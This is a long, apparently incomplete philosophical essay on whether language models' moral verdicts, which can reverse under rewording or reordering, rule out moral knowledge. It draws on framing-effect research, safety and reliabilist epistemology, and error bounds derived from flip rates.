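# Do inconsistent moral judgments show that language models lack moral knowledge?

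## What it means to credit a language model with moral knowledge

Large language models are computer systems that learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them, and people ask these chatbots moral questions, such as whether to report a colleague, whether a lie was excusable, or who should get the last bed on a hospital ward. Sometimes a model reverses its answer when someone rewords the question. Some people think this shows that the models know nothing about right and wrong. Others reply that people waver in the same way, that models have no moral beliefs, that the tests are at fault, or that some of the changes are reasonable.

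An early example of inconsistency concerns the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reports that ChatGPT sometimes argued for sacrificing one life to save five and sometimes against it when researchers changed only the wording of the request. In an invented example of such rewording, one user asks "Is it right to divert the trolley and save five people?" and another asks "Is it right to kill one person with the trolley so that five others live?", though the facts are the same. The paper concludes that ChatGPT "lacks a firm moral stance". Whether it also lacks moral knowledge depends on how such answers come about and on what knowledge requires.

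### How a model produces a verdict

A model's verdict is the moral answer it gives to a case, such as "wrong", "permissible" or "option A". A model produces verdicts the same way it produces any other text. It takes in the prompt, which is everything the user or researcher has written, and computes a score for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. If token i has score z_i, its probability is exp(z_i / T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j / T) over all tokens j. T is the temperature, a setting the operator chooses. The program then samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Higher temperatures make the probabilities more even, and as the temperature approaches zero, the program almost always picks the most likely token.

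Suppose a model assigns "yes" a probability of 0.55 and "no" 0.45 at temperature 1. Two runs of the same prompt will contradict each other about half the time (2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.495). Near temperature zero, the same model answers "yes" on every run and looks settled. If a rewording moves six points of probability from "yes" to "no", it answers "no" every time instead. A model that starts with "yes" at 0.99 keeps its verdict through the same shift. So a reversal may reflect a large or small change in what the model computes, and we cannot tell which from the verdict alone.

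A language model's answers to the same moral dilemma can be split fairly evenly. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered "yes" to 41.5% of 1,000 requests for advice on the trolley problem and "no" to 30.7%. It discussed the dilemma without taking a side in another 26.1% and declined to answer the rest. Two replies picked at random would include one "yes" and one "no" about a quarter of the time. If the wording varied between requests, some of that spread comes from the wording rather than chance. OpenAI's o1-mini, which generates intermediate reasoning before it answers, said "yes" 99.2% of the time.

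Experimenters need two figures to tell whether a model's verdicts depend on wording. Test-retest disagreement is the share of cases in which the verdict changes when the identical prompt is run again. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the verdict differs between two presentations of the same case. A flip rate of 25% would be no evidence of sensitivity to wording if the model's test-retest disagreement were also 25%.

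The format of the question also matters. Many experiments use a forced choice, where the model must pick one of a fixed set of answers. Researchers can then count the model's answers, or compare the probabilities of "A" and "B" without sampling. A free answer lets the model qualify its judgment or decline to give one, but a person or another model has to classify the reply. More than a quarter of GPT-4o's replies to trolley problems took no side, and a forced choice would have put each of them on one side or the other.

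### Changes of presentation and changes of fact

A presentation change alters how someone puts a case or question and is meant to leave everything morally relevant as it was. Take an employee who reads a colleague's private messages to find out whether he is stealing. The changes at issue are these:

- paraphrase: the employee "read" the messages, or "looked through" them;
- the order and labels of the options: "A: wrong, B: permissible" becomes "A: permissible, B: wrong", or numbers replace the letters;
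- yes/no wording: "Was it wrong?" becomes "Was it permissible?", so that a steady verdict now takes the opposite word;
- framing in the narrow sense: the description dwells on what the act protected or on what it cost, as when the same rescue appears as lives saved or as lives lost;
- narrator: the employee tells the story, or the colleague does, or a bystander;
- language: the same case in English, then in Hindi.

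A framing effect is a shift in verdict caused by any such change. In the philosophical debate, the term also covers order effects. The definition includes the words "meant to" because people can disagree about whether a given change really left the moral facts alone.

Small edits can alter those facts. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) compared people's moral ratings with those of four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1 70b. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than for the release of wrongfully convicted ones. The models largely rated the two campaigns alike, which was a mistake. Invariance, which means giving the same verdict on the same case under different presentations, is a merit only if the case is the same.

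Coherence, unlike invariance, is about whether a model's verdicts on different cases are consistent with each other and with the principles it accepts. In the footbridge variant of the trolley problem, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Asked about this case 1,000 times, GPT-4o never answered "yes" and answered "no" 89% of the time. It often approved of pulling the lever, but that isn't a failure of invariance because the lever and the footbridge are different cases. It would be a failure of coherence if the model also held that only the number of deaths counts. A model can be perfectly invariant and still hold contradictory principles, and a model with sensible principles can change its verdict when two options are presented in a different order. Most of the experiments on inconsistent verdicts test for invariance.

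### Conditions on knowledge

*The Analysis of Knowledge*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the three conditions from which most discussion starts: a person knows that p only if p is true, she believes that p, and she is justified in believing it. Whether a language model believes anything is a separate dispute. According to reliabilism, an influential school, justification depends on whether the process that led to the belief is reliable. A process is reliable when a high enough share of the beliefs it produces is true.

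A justified true belief can fall short of knowledge when it depends too much on luck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* retells Alvin Goldman's example of Henry, who drives through a town full of papier-mâché barns that look real from the road. He happens to look at one of the few real ones and believes, correctly and with good grounds, that there's a barn. But he would have formed a false belief if he had looked almost anywhere else, and most people hesitate to say that he knows. Timothy Williamson, Duncan Pritchard and Ernest Sosa have each defended a condition that explains this hesitation. Their shared idea, as the same encyclopedia's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* puts it, is that someone knows a truth only if her belief is safe, meaning that she could not easily have believed it falsely.

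A model can be reliable even if some of its correct answers are unsafe. Clear cases have an answer that nearly everyone accepts, unlike dilemmas, which set serious moral reasons against each other. A model that gets 97 out of 100 clear cases right is reliable by most standards, but one of those 97 answers may still be unsafe if swapping the two options would have produced the wrong one. How much this matters depends on which presentations count as easily possible, and the definition of safety does not settle that.

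Knowing that an act is wrong also differs from understanding why it is wrong. A patient can know from her doctor that two drugs are dangerous together without knowing how they interact, but then she couldn't work out whether they would still be dangerous at a different dose. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can work out what would make it permissible. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) makes a related distinction, by analogy with arithmetic, between predicting people's moral answers and being morally competent. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would reproduce their common errors, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, and predicting those answers would not make it good at mathematics.

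Models also predict human moral judgments less accurately than they can appear to. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a comparison of two OpenAI models with 940 people on 60 situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with the human averages but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. This finding concerns agreement with people, who can be wrong. Inconsistency threatens the more modest claim that a model knows *that* certain acts are wrong.

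All this assumes that some moral claims are true. *Limitations of Computational Morality* points out that proposals for artificial moral experts rest on a similar assumption, that moral expertise is possible. If no moral claim is true, then neither humans nor models have moral knowledge, whether or not their judgments are consistent. If moral verdicts express attitudes rather than state facts, the question becomes whether a model has a stable moral outlook, and inconsistency is directly relevant to that.

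### Three ways in which inconsistency could defeat the claim

A defeater is a fact or piece of evidence that removes a belief's justification or stops it from being knowledge. The philosopher John Pollock illustrated the two main kinds in *Defeasible Reasoning*. Someone has seen many white swans and concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, tells her that not all of them are. His report is a rebutting defeater because it gives her a reason to think her conclusion is false. Then Simon, whom she trusts, tells her that Herbert is incompetent. This is what Pollock calls an undercutting defeater, because it gives her a reason to doubt that Herbert's report is reliable evidence about swans. It gives her no reason to think the report is false, since an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident.

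Pollock also describes a stand-off in which a listener in a windowless room hears from one reliable witness that it is raining outside and from another that it is not. With nothing else to go on, the listener should believe neither. A user who gets two opposed verdicts from a model is in much the same position, except that both verdicts come from one source. Each verdict rebuts the other, and the contradiction is also some evidence that the model is unreliable.

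In one sense, inconsistency is a defeater if it shows that a condition on knowledge fails. The model need not be aware of the defeater, just as Henry is unaware of the fake barns. If a trivial rewording would have reversed a model's correct verdict, the verdict was not safe. If reversals are common, the process is not reliable either, because one of two opposite verdicts on the same case must be false. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong built an argument of this type about human moral intuitions. Defenders of a model's knowledge could reply that some facts only look like defeaters. In a well-known case that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, a witness correctly believes that he saw Tom Grabit steal a library book. Tom's mother claims that Tom was abroad and that his twin was in the library, but she is a compulsive liar and there is no twin. Many would say that the witness still knows,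 despite her misleading testimony. A record of reversals could be misleading in a similar way if they all arose from a test format that reveals nothing about the model's ordinary answers.

Inconsistency might instead give the model a reason to distrust its verdict. Defeaters of this sort are mental states, such as the belief that one's own judgment is unreliable, and they can remove the justification even for a true belief. They work only if the subject has the relevant information. Users who get opposite verdicts usually get them in separate conversations, and the model has no access to one conversation from the other. It would have the information if a user pasted the contrary answer into the chat. Philosophers also disagree about how much self-knowledge such defeat requires. *Undercutting Defeat* reports Scott Sturgeon's view that a defeater undercuts a belief only in combination with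 beliefs about what that belief is based on. The paper accepts this view for beliefs that do not rest on inference, but for inferred beliefs it sides with Pollock, who requires no such additional belief. If Sturgeon is right about both kinds of belief, a model with no beliefs about the basis of its verdicts cannot lose its justification in this way, though its actual unreliability may still count against it.

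The third possibility concerns the people who assess the model rather than the model's own state. They have seen it give good answers and infer that it has moral knowledge. Learning that a rewording would have produced the opposite answer undercuts that inference, as Simon's remark undercuts Herbert's. This removes a reason to credit the model with knowledge but doesn't prove that it has none. Better evidence, such as consistent verdicts across many wordings, could justify crediting it with knowledge again.

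### Why people credit models at all

Much of the evidence that could be undercut consists of ratings. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or was not wrong. A philosophy undergraduate had written one passage in each pair and GPT-4 the other. The researchers used the best student passages from a class of 68 and GPT-4's first response each time. Participants, who did not know that a machine was involved, rated GPT-4's passages as more intelligent, rational, trustworthy, fair and virtuous, and agreed with them more, but compassion ratings did not differ. After participants were told that a computer had written one passage in each pair, 80% of them identified it more than half the time.

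A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the high ratings to style. Some evidence supports this. GPT-4's passages were somewhat longer, and when asked how the two sources differed, about 70% of participants mentioned length and about as many mentioned word choice. Some of the acts were also very easy to judge. Both sources judged a robbery at gunpoint to be wrong, so raters were comparing the explanations and learned little about which source gets verdicts right.

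*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) uses harder cases and a stronger human comparison. It compares GPT-4's advice on 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column, with the advice of the column's author, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. In the first study, online participants, MBA students and a small panel of scholars and clergy judged the advice without knowing its source. Ratings of usefulness did not differ between the two sources. In direct comparisons, raters preferred the model's advice 57% of the time, which was barely statistically significant. The experts preferred it 55.5% of the time, but there were too few of them for that figure to mean much. In a second study of 642 people, participants preferred AI advice in 27.4% of dilemmas before reading any. The share rose to 46.8% among those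 who read both pieces of advice with the sources named, and to 53.7% among those who read them without names.

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, found a similar split with 230 people and much older GPT-3.5 models. In footbridge-type dilemmas, participants agreed more with the model's answers than with human ones, although the effect was significant for only one of the two models. Across all scenario types, they agreed less with answers they believed a machine had written.

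These studies measure how good an answer looks to someone who reads it once. Aharoni and colleagues' raters saw one GPT-4 passage per act, so they could not tell whether rewording the question would have reversed it. Neither could the users in the ChatGPT trolley study. The researchers recruited 1,851 US residents, showed each of them advice either for or against the sacrifice, and analysed the 767 who later identified both the advice and the adviser correctly. The advice influenced their judgments, even though ChatGPT had argued for both sides. Influence on conduct is less certain. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants judged model advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but their donation decisions were no different from those of people who had received no advice.

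## The case that inconsistency rules out moral knowledge

The case against moral knowledge starts from how a model would have answered if the question had been worded differently. Philosophers first made this argument about people. In *Framing Moral Intuitions*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2008) argued that because wording and order affect human moral judgments, our moral intuitions lack the standing that many philosophers had given them.

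### Sinnott-Armstrong's argument about people

Sinnott-Armstrong was arguing against moral intuitionism, the view that some people are justified in some moral beliefs without having to infer them from anything else. If every belief needs support from another justified belief, the chain of support either goes on forever or comes back to where it began. Hebert (2013), in *Sinnott-Armstrong on intuitionism*, explains that intuitionists hope to stop this regress with beliefs that need no support. Sinnott-Armstrong counts a moral belief as an intuition if the believer holds it firmly and does not base it on an inference.

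His argument, which Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, sets out in full, has four premises. In paraphrase:

1. Suppose we form moral intuitions in conditions that make them unreliable, and we ought to know it. Then those intuitions lack justification unless inference confirms them.
2. Where framing effects influence moral intuitions, the intuitions are unreliable.
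3. Framing effects influence moral intuitions in many circumstances.
4. We ought to know that they do.

It follows that our moral intuitions in those circumstances need inferential confirmation. Premise 1 rests on the idea that evidence of unreliability creates a need to check. If a thermometer has given two different readings for the same bath, its owner should check it against another thermometer, even if the latest reading happens to be right. To have inferential confirmation, a believer only has to be able to infer her belief from other things she believes, whether or not she actually does so.

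The argument includes the words "we ought to know" because many philosophers think unreliability destroys justification only when the believer is aware of it or should be. In 2011 Sinnott-Armstrong restated the argument in twelve steps and limited it to "informed adults". His examples of the uninformed are children and medieval peasants, according to Hermann (2017) in *Sinnott-Armstrong's Empirical Challenge to Moral Intuitionism*.

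The later version also explains how a general finding can bear on a particular belief. Suppose 60% of the wine sold in California was made there. Someone who buys a glass in California and knows nothing else about it should put the probability that it is Californian at 0.6. She should lower that probability if she learns that it came from a shop where 99% of the wine is Italian. Similarly, an informed adult who knows that a large share of moral beliefs are false should think each of her own is just as likely to be false, unless she has evidence that it belongs to a more reliable class. But that evidence would give her belief inferential support. Hermann objects that people do not treat their moral convictions this way, and that it is odd to imagine someone assigning a probability to her belief that cruelty is wrong. The objection is weaker for models, because it is not odd to assign an error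 rate to a machine's answers.

### The argument restated for a language model

Premise 3 carries over to language models most easily. People can't forget one wording of a case before reading the other, so many studies give the two wordings to different groups and compare the results. A model can be given each wording in a separate conversation, with no memory of the other, so the experimenter can count reversals case by case. Models do reverse their judgments. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that their verdicts about blame shifted with the point of view of the story, and *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) found that they contradicted their own earlier outputs under a single ethical stance.

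Premise 4 is the hardest to defend. A model asked once does not see its other answers. This is true of people too, to some extent, since nobody observes what she would have said under another wording, and premise 4 requires only that she know the general finding. A recent model may have that knowledge too, if its training text included papers about models' inconsistency. It is less clear that the model *ought* to apply the finding to its own answer, because a model replying to a single message usually can't return to the question later in different words, as a person can.

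One repair is to drop the clause, since a reliabilist can say that unreliability defeats justification whether or not anyone can notice it. Another is to shift the duty to the people who rely on the model, who can read the studies and reword the question themselves. But then the argument shows only that users are not justified in believing a verdict solely because the model gave it, which leaves open whether the model knows the answer.

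A related argument by the philosopher Regina Rini does not assume a duty to know. According to *Framing Effects*, a set of lecture notes on moral psychology, she argues that framing effects prevent philosophers from knowing whether their judgments respond only to ethically relevant factors, because introspection cannot separate those factors from the rest. The argument fits models well, since a single prompt contains no sign of how the model would have answered if the options had been in the opposite order. But its conclusion is weaker, because a person may know that an act is wrong without knowing everything that influenced her judgment.

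Sinnott-Armstrong's own conclusion is also narrower than the claim that models have no moral knowledge, because it concerns only justification without inferential confirmation. Even if a model's bare verdict that the employee was wrong to read his colleague's private messages is suspect, the model might still support it with reasons, such as that the colleague had not consented and that the employee could have reported his suspicion instead. Many current models write out such reasoning before they answer. The reasoning confirms the verdict only if the model would not have produced an equally fluent argument for the opposite verdict had the case been worded differently, and in the trolley study ChatGPT produced arguments for both sides.

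With these changes, the argument about models runs as follows:

1. If a model produces its verdicts in conditions that make them unreliable, they are not knowledge unless something independent confirms them.
2. If presentation changes often reverse a model's verdicts, the verdicts are unreliable in those conditions.
3. Presentation changes often reverse models' verdicts.

To conclude from this that models lack moral knowledge, a critic must add that independent confirmation is unavailable, perhaps because the reasons a model offers are no more stable than the verdicts they support. Each reason would then need confirmation too, which is the regress that worried the intuitionists. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks this regress leads to scepticism about morality, but Hebert denies that accepting the argument commits anyone to scepticism.

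### From inconsistency to error

Part of premise 2's step from reversals to unreliability is simple logic. Suppose a model judges the same case under two presentations, A and B, that don't differ in any morally relevant way. Then the same verdict is correct for both. If the model answers "wrong" under A and "permissible" under B, at least one of its verdicts is false, even if nobody can tell which.

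*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) presents a testing method based on this inference. The method finds errors where people cannot check individual answers, as with a chess program that plays better than any human. Rotating the board does not change who is winning in a position without pawns or castling, so if the program evaluates the rotated position very differently, at least one of its evaluations is wrong.

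The inference assumes that the two presentations are equivalent. Demaree-Cotton points out that logic alone does not rule out judging that turning the trolley is wrong when the case is described as killing one person and not wrong when it is described as saving five. The judgments conflict because we take anyone who accepts the first to be committed to the same verdict on every version that differs only in irrelevant ways, such as being read out in a Scottish accent.

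To count errors over many cases, let e_A be the share of verdicts that are false under A, e_B the share that are false under B, and f the flip rate. Each flipped case contains at least one false verdict, so

e_A + e_B ≥ f, and therefore the average error (e_A + e_B) / 2 ≥ f / 2.

If a model gives 200 verdicts on 100 cases, a flip rate of 10% means that at least 10 verdicts are false, an average error rate of at least 5%. A flip rate of 25% implies an average error rate of at least 12.5%, and a flip rate of 100% implies at least 50%. The errors need not be split evenly between A and B. With a flip rate of 25%, a model could be right in every case under A and wrong in a quarter of cases under B.

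These minimums are lower than people tend to expect. Two frames that can cause opposite beliefs guarantee that half of the resulting beliefs are false only if the frames have their effect every time (f = 100%). Demaree-Cotton suspects that some critics of moral intuitions draw that conclusion merely because the frames can have this effect. Sinnott-Armstrong suggests that a belief is not justified if it is reasonable to put its probability of error as high as 0.45. A critic relying on reversals alone would need a flip rate of 90% to establish that much error. Andow (2016) notes in *Reliable but not home free?* that reversals alone cannot show that someone's yes-or-no judgments are right less than half the time. Showing that would take outside evidence about which answers are correct.

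The bound also holds when there are more than two possible answers. With two, exactly one verdict in each flipped case is false. With three, both can be: a model might call an act obligatory under A and optional under B when it is in fact wrong. In general,

average error = f/2 + d/2 + s,

where d is the share of cases that receive two different false verdicts and s is the share that receive the same false verdict twice. Suppose 25 cases out of 100 flip, 5 of those get two false verdicts, and another 10 get the same false verdict both times. The average error is then 12.5% + 2.5% + 10% = 25%. *How many classifiers do we need?* (2024) divides disagreement in a similar way for groups of programs that sort items into categories. Extra categories can only push the error above f/2, provided that the categories exclude one another. "Wrong" and "wrong but understandable" can both be true of the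 same act, and a model that gives a verdict once and declines the next time has said nothing false by declining.

The bound also holds regardless of why the verdicts differ. Two contradictory answers to an identical prompt cannot both be true, so test-retest disagreement is evidence of error even when wording plays no part. A stricter bound applies to this kind of random variation. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015), a paper on machine learning theory, analyses a program that picks one of many "voters" at random each time it answers, so the same question can get different answers. A language model that samples its verdicts behaves in much the same way. If a question has two possible answers and each run is wrong with probability R, two independent runs disagree with probability 2R(1 − R), the chance that exactly one is wrong. When questions vary in difficulty, average disagreement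 is at most this figure, with R as the average error rate. Disagreement of 25% therefore requires an average error rate of at least 14.6%, and the disagreement can be measured without knowing the correct answers.

The model that answers "yes" with probability 0.55 is wrong 45% of the time if "yes" is correct and 55% of the time if "no" is correct. Even the lower rate matches Sinnott-Armstrong's figure. This is a strong reason not to rely on any single answer, but a weaker reason not to rely on the majority of many answers. As *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* also shows, individual answers can be wrong almost half the time on every question while the majority is always right.

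A low flip rate, however, does not limit how many of a model's moral judgments are wrong. A model that answers "permissible" to every question has a flip rate of zero and is mistaken about every wrongful act. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured how often models are consistently wrong on finance questions, where the correct answers are known. They took 200 questions from each of four sets, altered them in up to ten ways, including paraphrase, translation and reordered options, and gave them to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 60% had a consistency score of at least 0.8 out of 1. In more than three-quarters of those, the model gave the identical wrong answer to every variant. Their counts also imply that highly consistent answers were wrong less often, about 6% of the time compared with 34% for the others. Moral errors may follow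 a different pattern.

Agreement is even less informative when there are only two options. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves that a model's answers can agree strongly and still be wrong only if its errors concentrate on one wrong answer. Errors spread over many wrong answers show up as disagreement. When the choice is between "wrong" and "permissible", every error on a question falls on the same answer.

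### Safety, sensitivity and necessary truths

An error rate for a whole set of verdicts does not show whether a particular correct verdict is knowledge. The safety condition, which requires that a belief could not easily have been false, is meant to settle this, but applied directly to morality it does not rule out any correct verdict as knowledge.

Philosophers often hold that basic moral truths are necessary, meaning they could not have been otherwise. The employee could have acted differently, and then the verdict on him might have been different too. But if an act with exactly these features is wrong, it is hard to see how an act with the same features could have been permissible. A necessary truth is not false in any possible situation, so nobody can believe it falsely. Every belief in a necessary truth therefore counts as safe, even one adopted by tossing a coin.

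Robert Nozick's sensitivity condition has the same problem. Under it, someone knows that p only if she would not believe p if p were false. On the standard analysis of such conditionals, a conditional with an impossible "if" clause is automatically true. If torturing people for fun is necessarily wrong, it is impossible for it not to be wrong, so any model would meet the condition, even a program that printed "wrong" in reply to every message.

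The usual repair is to assess the method as well as the proposition. A belief is safe only if the method that produced it could not easily have produced a false belief on the same question or a closely similar one. Suppose someone tosses a coin to settle whether 17 × 19 is 323, and the coin comes up "yes". Her belief is a necessary truth, so it could not have been false. But the coin could easily have come up "no", and she would then have falsely believed that 17 × 19 is not 323, so her method is unsafe and she does not know that 17 × 19 is 323.

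A model's method is whatever process takes it from a prompt to a verdict. If the model correctly judges that the employee acted wrongly, but would have answered "permissible" with the options in the other order, the process could easily have produced a false belief. The verdict is then unsafe even if the moral truth is necessary. The repaired condition also rules out knowledge in some cases that flip rates do not detect. A model that condemns every act is consistent, and it is right to condemn torture. But the same process would have led it to condemn feeding a neighbour's cat, so its verdict on torture does not count as knowledge if the two questions are similar enough.

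Much depends on what counts as "easily" and "closely similar". Swapping the order of two options produces about as close an alternative as possible, since whoever typed the question could have listed them the other way round and changed nothing else. A prompt that a tester found only after hundreds of attempts to reverse a verdict is more remote. In chess experiments by Fluri and colleagues, a deliberate search for positions that exposed contradictions found up to nine times as many as a random sample did. Finding some prompt that reverses a verdict is therefore weak evidence that the verdict was unsafe as people ordinarily ask the question, while a reversal caused by the order of the options is much stronger evidence.

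### True by luck

The same reversals support an argument about robustness, which here means keeping a correct verdict across the range of presentations a model is likely to meet. Suppose a model leans towards whichever option is labelled B. When asked about the private messages with the options "A: permissible" and "B: wrong", it correctly answers B. If the labels had been swapped, it would still have answered B and been mistaken. The labels were arbitrary, so the verdict is true by an accident unrelated to privacy or theft. Similarly, a stopped clock may be right at noon, but nobody learns the time from it. On this view, a true verdict that a change of label would have reversed is true by luck, and a belief that is true by luck is not knowledge.

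If a model answers correctly under one wording and declines to answer under all others, it does not risk a false belief. Its verdict may therefore be safe, but it is not robust. Nozick's account also included a similar condition, that if p were still true in slightly different circumstances, the person would still believe it. A belief does not meet this condition just because p is a necessary truth, and a verdict that depends on labels fails it.

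Unlike Sinnott-Armstrong's argument, the argument from luck does not depend on how often a model is wrong overall. It applies only to the individual verdicts that would have flipped. If exchanging labels reverses 10% of verdicts, that test does not count against the other 90%. A critic can add further tests, but how many more verdicts they call into question depends on whether they reverse the same ones. If ten different changes each reversed 10% of verdicts independently, only about 35% would stay the same under all ten (0.9 to the power of 10). If the same close calls flipped every time, 90% would stay the same. Demaree-Cotton raised this question about people and knew of no research on how several framing effects combine.

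The charge of luck is also more convincing when a judgment changes after labels are swapped than when it changes after a clumsy paraphrase. Swapping labels leaves the information about the case unchanged, while a clumsy paraphrase can obscure a fact that matters. A mathematician may fail to solve a badly stated problem but solve a clear version of it, and we do not usually call that success luck.

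### Where an opponent can resist

Some error is compatible with knowledge, so a defender of models can accept the arithmetic and deny that it rules out moral knowledge. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, which plays at a superhuman level, and found that in some positions rotating or mirroring the board changed its estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69%. Failures of that size were rare. On a scale from −1 to 1, its evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of 200,000 positions. It would be strange to conclude that the program knows nothing about chess. Demaree-Cotton similarly argues that, in people, framing effects change too few judgments to defeat justification. *Framing Effects* also finds no convincing argument from framing effects alone.

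A high error rate on one set of cases may not extend to others. Hebert objects that the studies Sinnott-Armstrong cites do not support a conclusion about all moral intuitions. A critic who measures a model's reversals on dilemmas and then denies that it knows robbery is wrong overgeneralizes in a similar way. Learning that a verdict concerns a clear case is like learning which shop the bottle came from in the wine example.

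An opponent can also dispute whether the two presentations describe the same case, or whether the two answers conflict. If both options in a dilemma are permissible and the prompt asks which one the model would choose, the model can choose A today and B tomorrow without contradicting itself, and the f/2 bound does not apply. Demaree-Cotton's count excludes studies that asked people only for a choice, because choosing an action differs from judging it. Many forced-choice tests of models leave it unclear whether the model is supposed to choose an action or judge it.

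Defenders of moral knowledge in language models gain less by denying that the models' verdicts express beliefs. A model without moral beliefs has no false ones, so its reversals would not be errors of judgment. But if knowledge requires belief, such a model has no moral knowledge.

Finally, an opponent can reject the standard because people would fail it too. That reply would not trouble Sinnott-Armstrong, who devised the argument to show that people's unconfirmed intuitions do fail. But anyone who wants to apply the argument to models and not to people needs to identify a relevant difference between the two.

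## The reply that human moral judgment is inconsistent too

People also change their moral verdicts when someone describes the same case differently, and few conclude from this that nobody knows anything about right and wrong. If people can have moral knowledge despite these reversals, it seems unfair to deny it to a model that reverses its verdicts no more often. The strength of this reply depends on how often people's verdicts change. Sinnott-Armstrong called the probability of error large but, as Demaree-Cotton complains, he never estimated it from the studies he cited.

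### How likely a frame is to decide the verdict

Demaree-Cotton thinks the reliability of moral intuitions depends less on whether framing effects exist than on how likely a frame is to determine a given judgment. A frame determines a judgment if the person would have formed an incompatible belief had only the frame changed. She rewrites Sinnott-Armstrong's second premise to say that intuitions are unreliable if framing is *sufficiently likely* to determine them. The third premise must then make the quantitative claim that framing is this likely to determine them in many circumstances.

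She gets the numbers by subtraction. If 90% of people call an act right under one frame and 20% do under another, someone picked at random has a 70% chance of having answered differently under the other frame. Her worked example is a 1996 experiment by Haidt and Baron. Nick is selling a 1984 Mazda, and a third of the cars from that year break down at 50,000 miles. When Kathy, a possible buyer, asks which year had the defect, he lies and says 1983. Participants rated how immoral this was if Kathy was a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. Of those who read the stranger version first, 88% rated lying to a friend as worse than lying to a stranger, compared with 66% of those who read the friend version first. So the order decided the comparison for 22% of people and made no difference for the other 78%.

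Demaree-Cotton repeated the subtraction for 30 reported effects, mostly order effects. On average, 79.8% of verdicts would have stayed the same under the other frame, with figures ranging from 60% to 96%. The lowest figures come from an experiment with only 25 people in each group. The average excludes 12 comparisons in her table that showed no significant effect. Including their raw differences would raise it to about 84%. Sinnott-Armstrong's example of too much error was a probability of .45, which means being right 55% of the time. Demaree-Cotton is inclined to think that 80% is good enough for some initial justification, though she is less sure about figures in the seventies.

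Even 80% may make people look less consistent than they are, because journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. McDonald (2021) pooled 146 experiments (49,564 participants) on whether describing the same thing in positive or negative terms changes people's responses. The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, but it fell to 0.22 after a correction for publication bias. If people's ratings follow a bell curve and the line between "wrong" and "permissible" lies midway between the average ratings for the two descriptions, an effect of 0.50 changes the share of people on one side of the line by about 20 percentage points, and an effect of 0.22 changes it by about 9.

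### What the subtraction leaves out

The difference between two percentages is a net figure, so reversals in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose that 54% of people would rate Nick's lie to a friend as worse in either order, 34% only if they read the stranger version first, and 12% only if they read the friend version first. The experiment would still find 88% with the stranger version first and 66% with the friend version first, but the order would have changed the comparison for 46% of people instead of 22%. Demaree-Cotton assumes that nobody shifts in the opposite direction to the net effect. Experiments that show each person only one order cannot test this assumption, which matters most when the net difference is small. In the comparison with the 96% figure, 62% of people gave a verdict in one order and 66% gave it in the other. Those results are compatible with the order changing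 the verdict of anywhere from 4% to 72% of people.

A within-subject experiment avoids the problem by giving both versions to the same people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that comparing separate groups cannot by itself give an accurate estimate of framing effects. They tested four types of framing effect within subjects and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments, a narrower claim than one about moral intuitions in general.

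*Fallible but improvable* (2026) describes a larger experiment in which 1,313 people rated five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. At first, 62% of the paired ratings were inconsistent. The researchers counted any gap as inconsistent, even one between 5 and 6, so the 62% is not a flip rate and can't be compared directly with the 20% figure. The average gap was about one point, so many of these people probably leaned the same way on both cases.

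As Andow points out, finding that 80% of verdicts would stay the same doesn't show that 80% are correct. If exactly 20% of verdicts flip, the f/2 bound implies only that the average error rate is at least 10%. So Demaree-Cotton's survey shows that these framing effects don't prove an error rate of 45%, but it can't show that the true rate is lower.

Many of the judgments in her table are also comparisons. In the Mazda experiment, the order changed whether people thought it worse to cheat a friend than a stranger, but they may not have changed their minds about the lie itself. Andow suspects that order affects such comparisons less than it affects how strongly people judge a single case.

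Andow mainly argues that framing can weaken or strengthen a moral intuition without reversing it. He imagines John and Jane, who both think it wrong to claim benefits without a legal entitlement and both think the state should support people with certain disabilities. John feels strongly only about the first and Jane only about the second, so they are likely to design different benefit systems. In a trolley experiment that Andow cites, the order of the cases had a large effect, shifting average ratings by 0.74 to 0.95 standard deviations. Something similar could happen in a language model. If a rewording lowered the probability of "wrong" from 0.95 to 0.6, the model's most likely verdict would be the same, but it might no longer treat the wrong as serious enough to outweigh a competing consideration. Andow suggests that philosophers should rely only on an intuition's direction and ignore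 its strength, but he doubts that they could fully do so.

### Professional philosophers

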